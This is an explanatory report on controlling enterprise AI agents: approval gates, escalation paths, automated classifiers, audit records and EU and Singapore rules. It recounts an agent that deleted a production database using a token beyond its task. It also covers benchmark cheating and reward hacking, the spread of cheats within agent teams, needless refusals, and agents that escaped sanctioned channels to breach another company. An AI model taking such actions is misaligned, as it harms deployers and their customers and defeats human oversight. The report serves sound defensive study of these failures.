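# Escalation, audit trails and unexpected decisions in enterprise AI agents

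## What enterprise agents do and how their decisions go wrong

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, changing a record or sending a message. Companies now let agents move money, answer customers and change live software. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent in its own operations. A person decides whether to act on a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may mistakenly delete a file or pay a refund before anyone checks.

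Deployers therefore need ways to handle unexpected decisions, which are actions or refusals that the people responsible did not foresee or would not have authorised, whether or not they do harm. One way is escalation, which passes a decision from the agent to a person and can be triggered by the agent, a rule or a monitoring system. Another is the audit record, a stored account of an agent's actions and their context that others can later use to reconstruct and judge what happened.

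### How an agent works

An agent is a language model running inside a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. A program around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then generates either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for a piece of software to do something. If it generates a tool call, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user with no further tool calls.

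Suppose a customer writes that a shop has charged her card twice, and the shop has given an agent the goal of settling billing complaints. The prompt contains her message, the refund policy and three tools: an order lookup, the payment system and email. The model first generates a call to look up the order. The result shows two charges of $40, one minute apart, and the model then generates a call to refund $40. This call includes a credential, often a password-like string called a token, and the payment system issues the refund if the token permits it. The agent then sends a confirmation email and writes a closing message. The model chose each step from what the prompt contained at that moment, without a sequence written in advance.

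The model only generates text and other software carries out the action, so a deployer can put a check between the two steps. The AI developer Anthropic, whose documentation describes the same loop for its Claude models, lets deployers intercept, change or block a tool call before it runs. If a call is blocked, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

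A written rule such as "Never refund more than $100 without asking" reaches the model as text in the prompt. It makes some outputs more likely than others but doesn't physically prevent any action. The rule can also get lost when a long task approaches the maximum prompt length, because the software then replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this, and advises keeping lasting rules in a file that the software inserts with every request.

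### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 an agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers depended on. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted on X the next day.

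The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system where developers try out changes, it encountered a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, a virtual disk, at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service instructions, and the API carried it out without requiring confirmation. It took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production data.

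The backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had any record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway could not say whether it could recover the data. It eventually did, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that Crane and Railway had both confirmed the restoration.

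Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), matches Crane's account of the order of events but differs on the tokens and the backups.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes, so every token gave full administrator access. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access: the whole account, one workspace, one project (which a customer can narrow to one environment), and a sign-in scheme for outside applications with finer permissions. The PocketOS token had account-wide access, and Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. Railway is probably right that narrower tokens existed. But Crane's complaint is still partly valid, because the account, workspace and project tokens differ in how much of a customer's property they reach, and Abdelwahab describes none that would permit domain changes but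 forbid deletions. A token confined to the production environment, where work on live domains would likely happen, might still have allowed the command.

Crane quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps disaster copies offsite, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. The recovery supports Railway's account, though Abdelwahab does not say which copy the restored data came from. Whether the backups still existed made no difference to the rental businesses on Saturday morning, because for thirty hours nobody could locate one.

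The two companies also emphasize different causes of the failure. Crane blamed Cursor for safety rules that did not hold and Railway for an API that destroyed data on one request. Abdelwahab points out that the API treated the agent's command like one from an ordinary script with a valid token. In the dashboard, the same deletion would have taken effect only after 48 hours, and a customer could have cancelled it in that time. Railway later extended that window to the API, according to its product notice of 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Abdelwahab overstates the protection offered by Railway's special connection for agents, recommending it because its fixed set of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". The PocketOS agent did its damage by bypassing the interfaces built for it, using a token it found on disk.

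Crane also published the model's explanation. The model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken an instruction not to run destructive commands the user had not requested. It wrote this afterwards, in answer to a question, so the explanation is weak evidence of what produced the command. Crane does confirm that the project's rules contained an instruction of this kind, which did not prevent the command from running.

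### Four kinds of unexpected decision

The agent made two errors, which call for different remedies: it guessed wrong, and it deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete, using a token issued for another purpose. If the guess had been right and the volume had held only test data, PocketOS would have lost nothing of value, but the agent would still have made the second error.

An agent can make a wrong decision because it misunderstands the situation. For example, an accounts agent might cancel an invoice as a duplicate when the supplier had made two identical deliveries. The agent was allowed to cancel duplicates. Better information would have prevented the mistake, but a tighter permission would not.

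The other is an action beyond the authority that people intended to give. For example, a sales agent told to draft a renewal offer finds a manager's login and uses it to send the customer a 30 per cent discount. The agent has exceeded its authority even if it is right that the customer would otherwise leave. The word "intended" matters because the software has usually granted the permission, as Railway's did, and the problem is that the token allows more than its owner had in mind.

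An agent can also take a shortcut that technically completes the task but defeats its purpose. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of open support tickets might close them without answering them. Researchers call this reward hacking when the agent exploits the check that decides whether the work is done. The result is easy to mistake for success because the ticket count does fall, and the agent may have made no factual error and used only the tools it was meant to use.

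Lastly, an agent may refuse or halt needlessly, when any competent person it asked would have told it to carry on. A payments agent stops at an invoice from a pest-control firm because the invoice lists poisons, and the firm goes unpaid. The surrounding software can also cause a halt. Anthropic's documentation describes an agent that repairs failing software tests in four turns of the loop. It runs the tests, reads the relevant files, edits one and tests again, then reports. With a cap of two turns, it would stop before the edit. Stopping is often right, though. The PocketOS agent, for example, should have stopped at the credential mismatch and asked.

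There is no reliable count of how often each kind occurs in business use. The closest substitute is *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, a public collection of 3,607 incidents that users reported on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the reports, sometimes placing one under several headings. "Overeagerness" covers 43.4 per cent of them, destructive actions 17.2 per cent, unauthorised access 6.6 per cent and reward hacking 6.0 per cent. The model rated the harm negligible in 40.7 per cent of reports, minor in 38.1 per cent and severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4 per cent.

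These complaints are unverified and come mostly from programmer communities, and nobody knows how many runs went without incident. They also overrepresent failures that are easy to notice, since people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about a ticket that an agent quietly closed without an answer. The published figures have no separate category for needless refusals, so the collection can't be used to measure the harm done by excessive caution.

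### How widely agents differ in taking shortcuts

Controlled tests provide better evidence about shortcuts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in a build cache, a store of software components that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

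| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

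Open-weight models are those that anyone can download and run. Cheating rates vary nearly as much among one company's models as between companies, with Google's ranging from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. A deployer that switches models to save money may therefore change how often its agents cheat, even if the task and instructions stay the same.

Small differences in the table are less meaningful. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, which covers the rates of several models near it. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. The rates therefore combine shortcuts with some actions that exceed the agent's intended authority. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

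A deployer cannot assume these rates apply to its own operations, because they depend heavily on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions, and the instructions told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated, but 94 per cent did once it contained a teammate's accepted cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems. On a fresh problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen only an empty record. A model with a low score when it works alone may behave quite differently in a company where dozens of agents read each other's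 output.

### Four views on control

If deployers cannot count on an agent to avoid all four kinds of error, they need another way to catch them, and practitioners disagree about what it should be. Some want every consequential action to wait at an approval gate until a person permits it. Others would have an automated reviewer, a separate model or classifier, allow or block each proposed action before it runs and send only the exceptions to people. A third group relies mainly on authority limits, which are restrictions enforced by software outside the agent, such as a spending cap or an access token without permission to delete storage volumes. Others put the audit record first, arguing that a deployer that can reconstruct what happened can correct the error, settle who was responsible and prevent a repeat. Most deployments combine several of these controls, so the disagreement is over which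 to rely on most for each kind of action.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Approval gates are worth the delay only if the people approving actions catch the bad ones among many good ones. Leaving only the exceptions to people works only if the agent or its reviewer can identify the decisions that need a person, including the small share of actions that nobody can undo. Authority limits would have saved PocketOS's database, but they don't prevent a mistaken refund below the cap, and limits that are too tight halt the agent needlessly. Another question is whether records show why an agent acted and who authorised it, or only that it acted. Because records come after the event, their value also depends on whether the deployer can still stop or reverse the action.

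## The case for human approval before consequential actions

If the command that deleted PocketOS's database had required human approval, someone could have refused it, and the rental businesses would have kept their bookings. Supporters of human approval base their argument on cases like this. They accept that asking a person is slow, but argue that for some actions the delay does far less harm than the mistakes it prevents.

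### Why a person should decide first

A company cannot recall a payment once a fraudster has withdrawn the money, or undo the leak of a confidential file once a competitor has read it. Controls on such actions need to work before the agent acts. EY's *Why agentic AI governance needs real-time trust layers*, which presents the views of the consultancy's David Guarrera, therefore recommends escalation paths that automatically send "high-impact or strategic calls" to people. It also describes 98 per cent accuracy as too low for critical work such as finance. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 payments would get 20 wrong.

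A person may also know things that the system does not, because much of what matters in a company is never written down. Bolling (2026), in *When the machine should stop and call a human*, gives the example of knowing which customer needs a phone call instead of another automated email. A debt-collection agent sees an invoice that is sixty days overdue, while the account manager knows that the customer's founder died last week. This supports asking the person who has that knowledge rather than whoever is free, since a reviewer in another department may know no more than the agent.

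Another argument for human approval is answerability. A worker who loses a job or a borrower who is refused a loan can reasonably expect that a person made the decision, can explain it and has the power to change it. Bolling asks which decisions "should stay distinctly human", and when in a task a person needs to be "involved, not just notified".

Supporters differ on how long approval should last. Guarrera compares it to training wheels, with more human involvement early on. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages that an agent moves through by showing that it is reliable. The agent first only advises, then shares the work with people, then carries out narrow tasks under review, and finally operates more independently within fixed policies. Bolling's question suggests that some decisions should stay with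 people however well agents perform. The disagreement comes from the reasons for approval. Better agents make fewer irreversible mistakes, and deployers can give them more of what people know, but neither improvement makes an agent answerable to the person it has harmed.

None of these writers measures whether approval works. Cheng and colleagues present their customer-service example as an illustration, not a test, and Bolling's leading example fits her argument poorly. By her account, about 1,200 instances of an OpenAI system found an unsanctioned way to communicate in July 2026 and breached the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's security team realised three days later that its own agents were responsible. An approval gate would have stood on the routes the developers intended, but the agents had left those routes, so stopping them would probably have taken tighter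 limits or better monitoring.

### How an approval gate works

A human approval gate sits between the model's tool call and the software that would carry it out. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes one in the company's toolkit for building agents, using a tool that cancels orders as an example.

The developer first marks the tool as needing approval, either always or only when a short piece of code finds that the call meets a condition. A shop could use this to hold every refund above $100 for approval. Unlike a rule in the prompt, the condition applies whatever the model generates.

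Suppose a customer asks to cancel order 123. The model generates the call, but the toolkit does not run the tool, because it needs approval and nobody has yet approved or rejected this call. At the end of that turn, the run pauses and returns a list of pending approvals, including any from other agents working under the first. The developer's program can save the state of the run in a database and shut down, so the request can wait overnight without a server running. The saved state includes any context the program gave the agent, and OpenAI advises developers to keep secrets such as passwords out of it.

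The developer using the toolkit is responsible for delivering the request to someone and returning the answer. If the reviewer approves, the run continues from where it stopped and the tool cancels the order. If the reviewer rejects the request, the model receives a message and generates its next step. The developer can let the reviewer write this message. The wording matters because a model that receives only "rejected" may try another way to achieve the same result. A reviewer who objects to the cancellation itself should say so.

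The deployer also needs a record of the answer to each approval request. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a documentation page from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, includes a sample table that stores each decision, who made it, when and why. However, its sample approval screen submits every approval under the name "admin". A deployer that copied the screen unchanged would have a record of every approval but not of who gave it.

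Cheng and colleagues define a gate by four settings: who must respond, what kind of response is needed, when the gate applies and how the request reaches the person. In their example, the person who asked the agent to write an email must approve it once it is written. A language model read the activity log and judged whether the "when" condition was met. A mistake by that model could let an action past the gate, so ordinary code is a safer trigger wherever the deployer can define the action in advance. Cheng and colleagues propose fixed rules for explicitly restricted behaviour and a model's judgement for ambiguous cases.

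Their "who" setting would not be strict enough for a payment, because the person who requested the money should not be the only one to approve it. Cloudflare's documentation includes a gate that requires several approvers and rejects a second approval from the same person.

An approval gate also covers only the routes where someone has placed it. A gate on a volume-deletion tool would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which bypassed such tools. PocketOS would have needed a gate on the agent's general ability to run commands, or a confirmation step at Railway's end.

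### Silence, delay and changed circumstances

A request may sit unanswered because the reviewer is asleep, on holiday or overloaded. Cloudflare's approval gates can wait for months, so the developer has to choose when a request expires. One sample sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. Another times out after seven days. The documentation suggests then escalating the request or rejecting it automatically.

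When nobody answers a request to approve an irreversible action, rejection is usually the right default. But doing nothing can also be harmful. If an agent asks at three in the morning to wipe a server that an intruder has entered, waiting until nine gives the intruder six more hours. The deployer can authorise a smaller, reversible action in advance, such as disconnecting the server from the network, and leave the wipe until someone answers.

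A developer can also get the default wrong by accident. Cloudflare's sample code for handling expired requests stops the task if no approval came back. Its simplest expense sample has the same seven-day limit but processes the expense without checking for an approval. If an expired wait returns an empty answer, as the first sample's code implies, a developer who copied the simpler one would pay every expense that nobody had reviewed. A developer can test for this by leaving a request unanswered until it expires.

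Circumstances may also change between the request and the answer. Suppose an agent asks on Friday to refund a customer $40, an employee issues the refund by phone on Saturday, and a manager approves the agent's request on Monday. The customer is then refunded twice. OpenAI's toolkit lets a developer supply fresh context when a run resumes, but someone still has to write the code that checks whether the refund is owed. That check should run immediately before the action, and if any fact behind the approval has changed, the request should go back to the reviewer. The agent's software may also change during a long wait. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved run so that the matching code can resume it.

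Finally, the action that runs must be the one the person approved. In agents built with Cloudflare's Code Mode, the model writes a short program that uses several tools. When the program reaches a call that requires approval, the software records the exact operation and its details, then pauses. After approval, it reruns the same program, takes the results of completed steps from its log instead of repeating them, and carries out the approved call. This prevents the model from composing a slightly different action after the person has agreed.

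OpenAI's toolkit has a looser option that approves a tool for the rest of the run. It saves time when an agent makes twenty similar harmless calls. But if a manager uses it while approving a $40 refund, the agent can refund $4,000 in the same run without further approval.

### Who receives the request

Most of these problems need an escalation path, the fixed arrangement that settles who receives a decision, with what information, by when, and what happens if nobody answers. Take an agent that pays suppliers. An email arrives asking the company to send future payments to a new bank account, and a $48,000 invoice from that supplier is due tomorrow. The request may be genuine, but forged emails of this kind are a common fraud. A complete path might look like this:

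| Recipient | When the request arrives | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Manager responsible for the supplier | Immediately | Approve, refuse or ask for more evidence |
| Manager's deputy | After one hour, or immediately if the manager is away | The same |
| Fraud specialist | When either of them doubts the email | Confirm or reject the new account |
| On-call finance team | After four hours, or outside working hours | Hold the payment and suspend the agent |

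If nobody answers within 24 hours, the request expires, the old bank details stay in place, and the invoice goes unpaid until someone deals with it. The supplier may complain about the late payment, but fixing that costs much less than sending $48,000 to a thief.

The deputy needs the same authority as the manager, or the request will wait in a second inbox. The specialist only needs to answer the one question that the manager cannot. The on-call team probably knows nothing about the supplier, so it is safest to let the team stop payments but not approve them, even when people are tired or the request is urgent. Each handover also needs to include the whole request and what earlier recipients did. Otherwise the fraud specialist may call the number in the suspicious email without knowing that the manager has already found it to be false.

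### What the request should contain

OpenAI's sample program shows the reviewer the agent's name, the tool and the details of the call, then asks for yes or no. That is enough to demonstrate the mechanism, but a manager who received it about a bank account would have to investigate from the beginning. A useful request contains:

- **The proposed action**, exactly as it will run: replace the account ending 4471 with the one ending 9026, then pay $48,000.
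- **The reason**: the supplier's email asks for the change, and the invoice is due tomorrow.
- **The evidence**: the original email with its sender's address, the invoice, and the history of payments to the old account.
- **The consequences** of acting and of waiting: the money leaves the company today, or the invoice becomes a day late.
- **How to undo it**: the company can restore the old account number at any time, but may never recover the payment.
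- **A bounded set of choices**: pay the new account, pay the old one, or hold the payment until someone has telephoned the supplier on a number already on file.

The evidence in an approval request should come from the original systems and not only from the agent's summary, because an agent that has misunderstood the situation will write a clear and confident request based on that misunderstanding. If the PocketOS agent had asked for permission, it would probably have described the volume as a staging volume, and a busy developer might have agreed. A request that also listed the live services using the volume, taken directly from Railway, would have given the developer a chance to notice the error.

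An approval request should make it easy for the reviewer to answer carefully. A reviewer who can only approve or reject must either refuse a payment that is probably genuine or risk a fraud. The request should include a third, one-click option to hold the payment and check it by phone, as a sensible manager would do anyway.

### Single steps, whole plans and finished work

A deployer can ask for approval at different points in a task. Approving individual steps gives the most control because the reviewer sees the exact action just before it happens, when most of the relevant facts are available. But it causes many interruptions, and the reviewer lacks context, so a step may look harmless by itself. Exporting a customer list and sending an email are each routine, but an agent that does both may be sending the list to an outsider.

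Approving a whole plan takes one decision and shows the reviewer where the task is heading. But the agent may depart from the plan when it meets something unexpected. PocketOS's developers would readily have approved a plan for the routine task in staging, but the deletion was the agent's response to a problem no one had foreseen. Approving a plan is therefore safest when software holds the agent to the approved actions and sends any new one back to the reviewer.

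The reviewer can instead judge finished work before it has any outside effect, as with the drafted email in Cheng and colleagues' example. This suits documents, software changes and batches of payments, because the agent can prepare them completely and leave the last step to a person. The reviewer then judges the actual result rather than a prediction of it. This approach does not suit work that has effects while it is being done, such as negotiating with a customer. It can also make refusal harder, because a reviewer with 40 pages of completed work is under pressure to accept a fault that would have been easy to correct in the plan.

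A deployer can combine approval of a plan with approval of individual actions. For example, it could approve the plan for moving customer records to a new system, let the agent copy and test the records without interruption, and require approval again before the agent deletes the old records.

### The review load

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each. The reviews would take about 33 hours, which is the full working day of more than four people. If only 5 per cent of the actions go to a person, the 50 reviews take 100 minutes.

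The second figure is the usual argument for selective approval, but it assumes that the selected actions take no longer to review than the rest and that the selection finds the wrong ones. The selected actions are likely to be the difficult ones, and if each takes ten minutes instead of two, the load is 500 minutes, again more than a full working day for one person. If ten of the 1,000 actions are wrong, a random 5 per cent would on average include one of them every two days, so the rule for selecting actions matters as much as the reviewer's judgement.

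A deployer can estimate roughly which actions deserve a gate. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *q* the chance that the reviewer notices, *L* the loss that the deployer could not recover afterwards, and *c* the cost of the review, including the delay. On money alone, the gate is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

If one action in 1,000 is wrong, reviewers notice 80 per cent of the wrong ones and each review costs $2 of someone's time, requiring approval saves money when the unrecoverable loss from a wrong action exceeds $2,500. That justifies reviewing the $48,000 payment to a new account but not a $40 refund. The 80 per cent is an assumption, and how often real reviewers miss dangerous actions is disputed. If they notice 20 per cent, the threshold rises to $10,000.

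The formula also assumes that reviews are independent, which is probably wrong. Every unnecessary request leaves reviewers with less attention for the next one, and Bolling considers attention scarce. Cloudflare's documentation accordingly recommends asking for confirmation only when an action has meaningful consequences, such as payments, emails and changes to data. Even that list may be too broad for an agent that sends 500 routine emails a day. The formula also leaves out accountability. A company may want a named person to be accountable for every dismissal, even if its agent is almost never wrong.

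### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that its existing definitions cover them, and that the high-risk rules apply to an agent only if it is classed as high-risk.

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration, asylum and border control, according to the European Commission. The National Law Review also lists credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore normally count as high-risk, but one that refunds a shop's customers or repairs software normally would not.

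The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Their original date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
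|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use before its compliance date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may not last long for agents, since deployers often replace the underlying model, and a regulator could treat that as a significant change.

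Two articles contain the main oversight duties. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current official wording, covers the system's design, so its duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice unexpected performance, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The people overseeing it must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control.

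The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think normal use presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend that use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

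Neither article requires a person to approve every action in advance. The closest rule covers remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example from camera footage. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

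Article 14 may still require something close to a gate for some agents. If a system only recommends whom to hire, its overseers can disregard its output before the company acts. If an agent sends the rejection letters itself, the power to override it has practical value only if the agent pauses first or the deployer can reverse the result. The requirement that overseers have authority and support also matters, because a reviewer with 33 hours of requests a day, or one whose manager punishes refusals, can sign an approval without really deciding anything.

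*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) is more pessimistic about compliance. It warns that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, may produce agents that evade oversight. It concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. The first task it sets for providers is to inventory everything the agent can do outside itself, including the data it moves and the systems it connects to. Anyone designing approval gates needs the same inventory, because they cannot require approval for an action they do not know the agent can take.

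The amendments may also narrow Article 14, because they let the Commission limit the article for some Annex I products where other product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. This power does not extend to Article 26, so deployers must still appoint capable overseers.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA) has issued guidance specifically for agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* states that people "must remain accountable" for agents, but that continuous oversight of every workflow "becomes impractical at scale".

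*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a January 2026 announcement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI), tells organisations to define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required". Deployers should first choose suitable tasks and limit the agent's independence and its access to tools and data, so the checkpoints apply to an agent whose powers are already restricted. The framework also covers technical controls, such as testing and lists of permitted services, and training for users.

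This framework is more specific about approval than the EU's two articles, and it covers ordinary business agents outside the high-risk class. It also accounts for the possibility that human oversight fails. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, it combines approval at significant checkpoints with human audits and automated monitoring. An audit could, for instance, compare a month of approvals with the results of the approved actions to show whether reviewers were catching mistakes or only adding a delay.

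## The case for automated review with people handling exceptions

Supporters of automated review argue that approval gates wear out the people who staff them. Someone who answers dozens of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, stops reading them closely. If software judged the routine actions, people would receive only the few that need human judgment and could review each one carefully.

### What constant prompts do to reviewers

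Claude Code, Anthropic's software-writing agent, used to ask its user before most commands and file changes. In March 2026 users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August they accepted 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Approval rates this high don't prove carelessness, because most of the prompts probably concerned harmless commands. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when a request gives them something substantial to judge. In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most approved a dangerous command that appeared among routine ones.

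Constant prompts also drive people to switch the checks off. As of June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules permitted nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found similar habits inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users of its Codex agent allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers any Python program. A strict approval policy can therefore protect a deployer less than a looser one that people will tolerate.

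### How auto mode reaches a decision

In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer that Anthropic calls the classifier makes most of these decisions. In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). She means the ones on her laptop, but the agent prepares a command that would delete branches on the company's shared server.

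Claude Code checks the permission rules first. A deny rule blocks a matching action, an ask rule sends it to the user, and an allow rule normally lets it run. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit almost any command. Otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier.

If no rule matches, the agent can generally read files and edit those in the project folder, where version control lets the developer review the changes. This doesn't apply to sensitive files, such as the agent's own configuration. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands like the one that would delete the branches.

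The classifier must decide whether the user authorised the specific action, not just the goal it serves. Under Anthropic's rules, anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tries to delete branches on the shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the request didn't mention the server and the deletion may be irreversible. To clear the block, the developer has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, which here is that the branches are on the server.

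The same reasoning applies to the PocketOS deletion. Under auto mode's default rules, the classifier should block an agent that searches for access tokens after a login error, or that deletes a stored resource it did not create and the user did not name. To apply these rules, the classifier would not have needed to determine whether the volume held test data or live bookings.

### What the classifier receives

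The classifier receives only the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because an agent could write a persuasive but false justification, such as claiming that it had created the branches itself. It also does not receive the results of tool calls, because attackers can plant instructions in web pages and files. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

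When Anthropic gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results as well, it became worse at catching actions that went too far. When the classifier received only tool calls, it missed the fewest such actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The classifier doesn't see tool results, so if an agent cancels a computing job called "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. This would matter more in an accounts department. Whether an invoice is a duplicate depends on the supplier's records, which the agent receives as tool results. Without those records, a reviewer might stop an unauthorised payment but would probably miss a mistaken one. Deployers can partly fix this with code that passes selected facts to the classifier.

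In the version Anthropic described in March, the classifier worked in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check, tuned to err towards blocking, flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff. A slower check then reasoned through the flagged actions and cut the false alarms to 0.4 per cent. But it also cleared some actions it should have stopped, which raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

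### Hard denials and checks on destinations

A specific instruction from the user can clear most blocks. Anthropic's configuration guide calls the blocks that can be cleared this way soft denials. They cover actions such as a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a code repository. Hard denials stay in place whatever the user says. The built-in hard denial covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

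Deployers can add hard denials in plain language, such as a ban on sending customer records outside the company, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action falls under the rule. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the organisation's central settings. This rule takes effect before the classifier runs, and developers cannot override it. It is also safer than telling the agent "don't push" in conversation, because the classifier stops enforcing that instruction if it is left out when the conversation is summarised.

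Whether sending data counts as a leak depends on where it goes. By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the repositories connected to it when the session began. The deployer can add other trusted places, such as the company's cloud storage and internal websites. The classifier also considers whether a repository is public, private or trusted, so an upload that is routine for the team's private repository may count as a leak if it goes to a public one. Sending passwords or personal data can still count as a leak even if the destination is private. The agent cannot get around the check by connecting a new repository during the session, because the classifier does not trust that repository either.

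### What happens after a block

Most blocks don't interrupt anyone. Anthropic designed Claude Code to give the agent the reason for a block and instruct it to find a safer route without working around the block. In the example, the agent could delete only the branches on the laptop, or ask the developer which ones she meant.

False alarms are the main reason for this design. Suppose 10,000 actions reach the classifier and the agent has overstepped in ten of them. At the error rates from March, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten, along with about 40 harmless actions. If every block went to a person, five out of six requests would be false alarms, and the fatigue would return. Sending the block back to the agent usually requires only another attempt.

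If the agent finds no safe route, it can ask the user for permission. The user can also open a list of blocked actions and let the agent retry one. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to manual approval. Deployers cannot change either threshold. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. Repeated blocks may mean that the agent is attempting something the user would refuse, or that the classifier has too little information about the company's systems.

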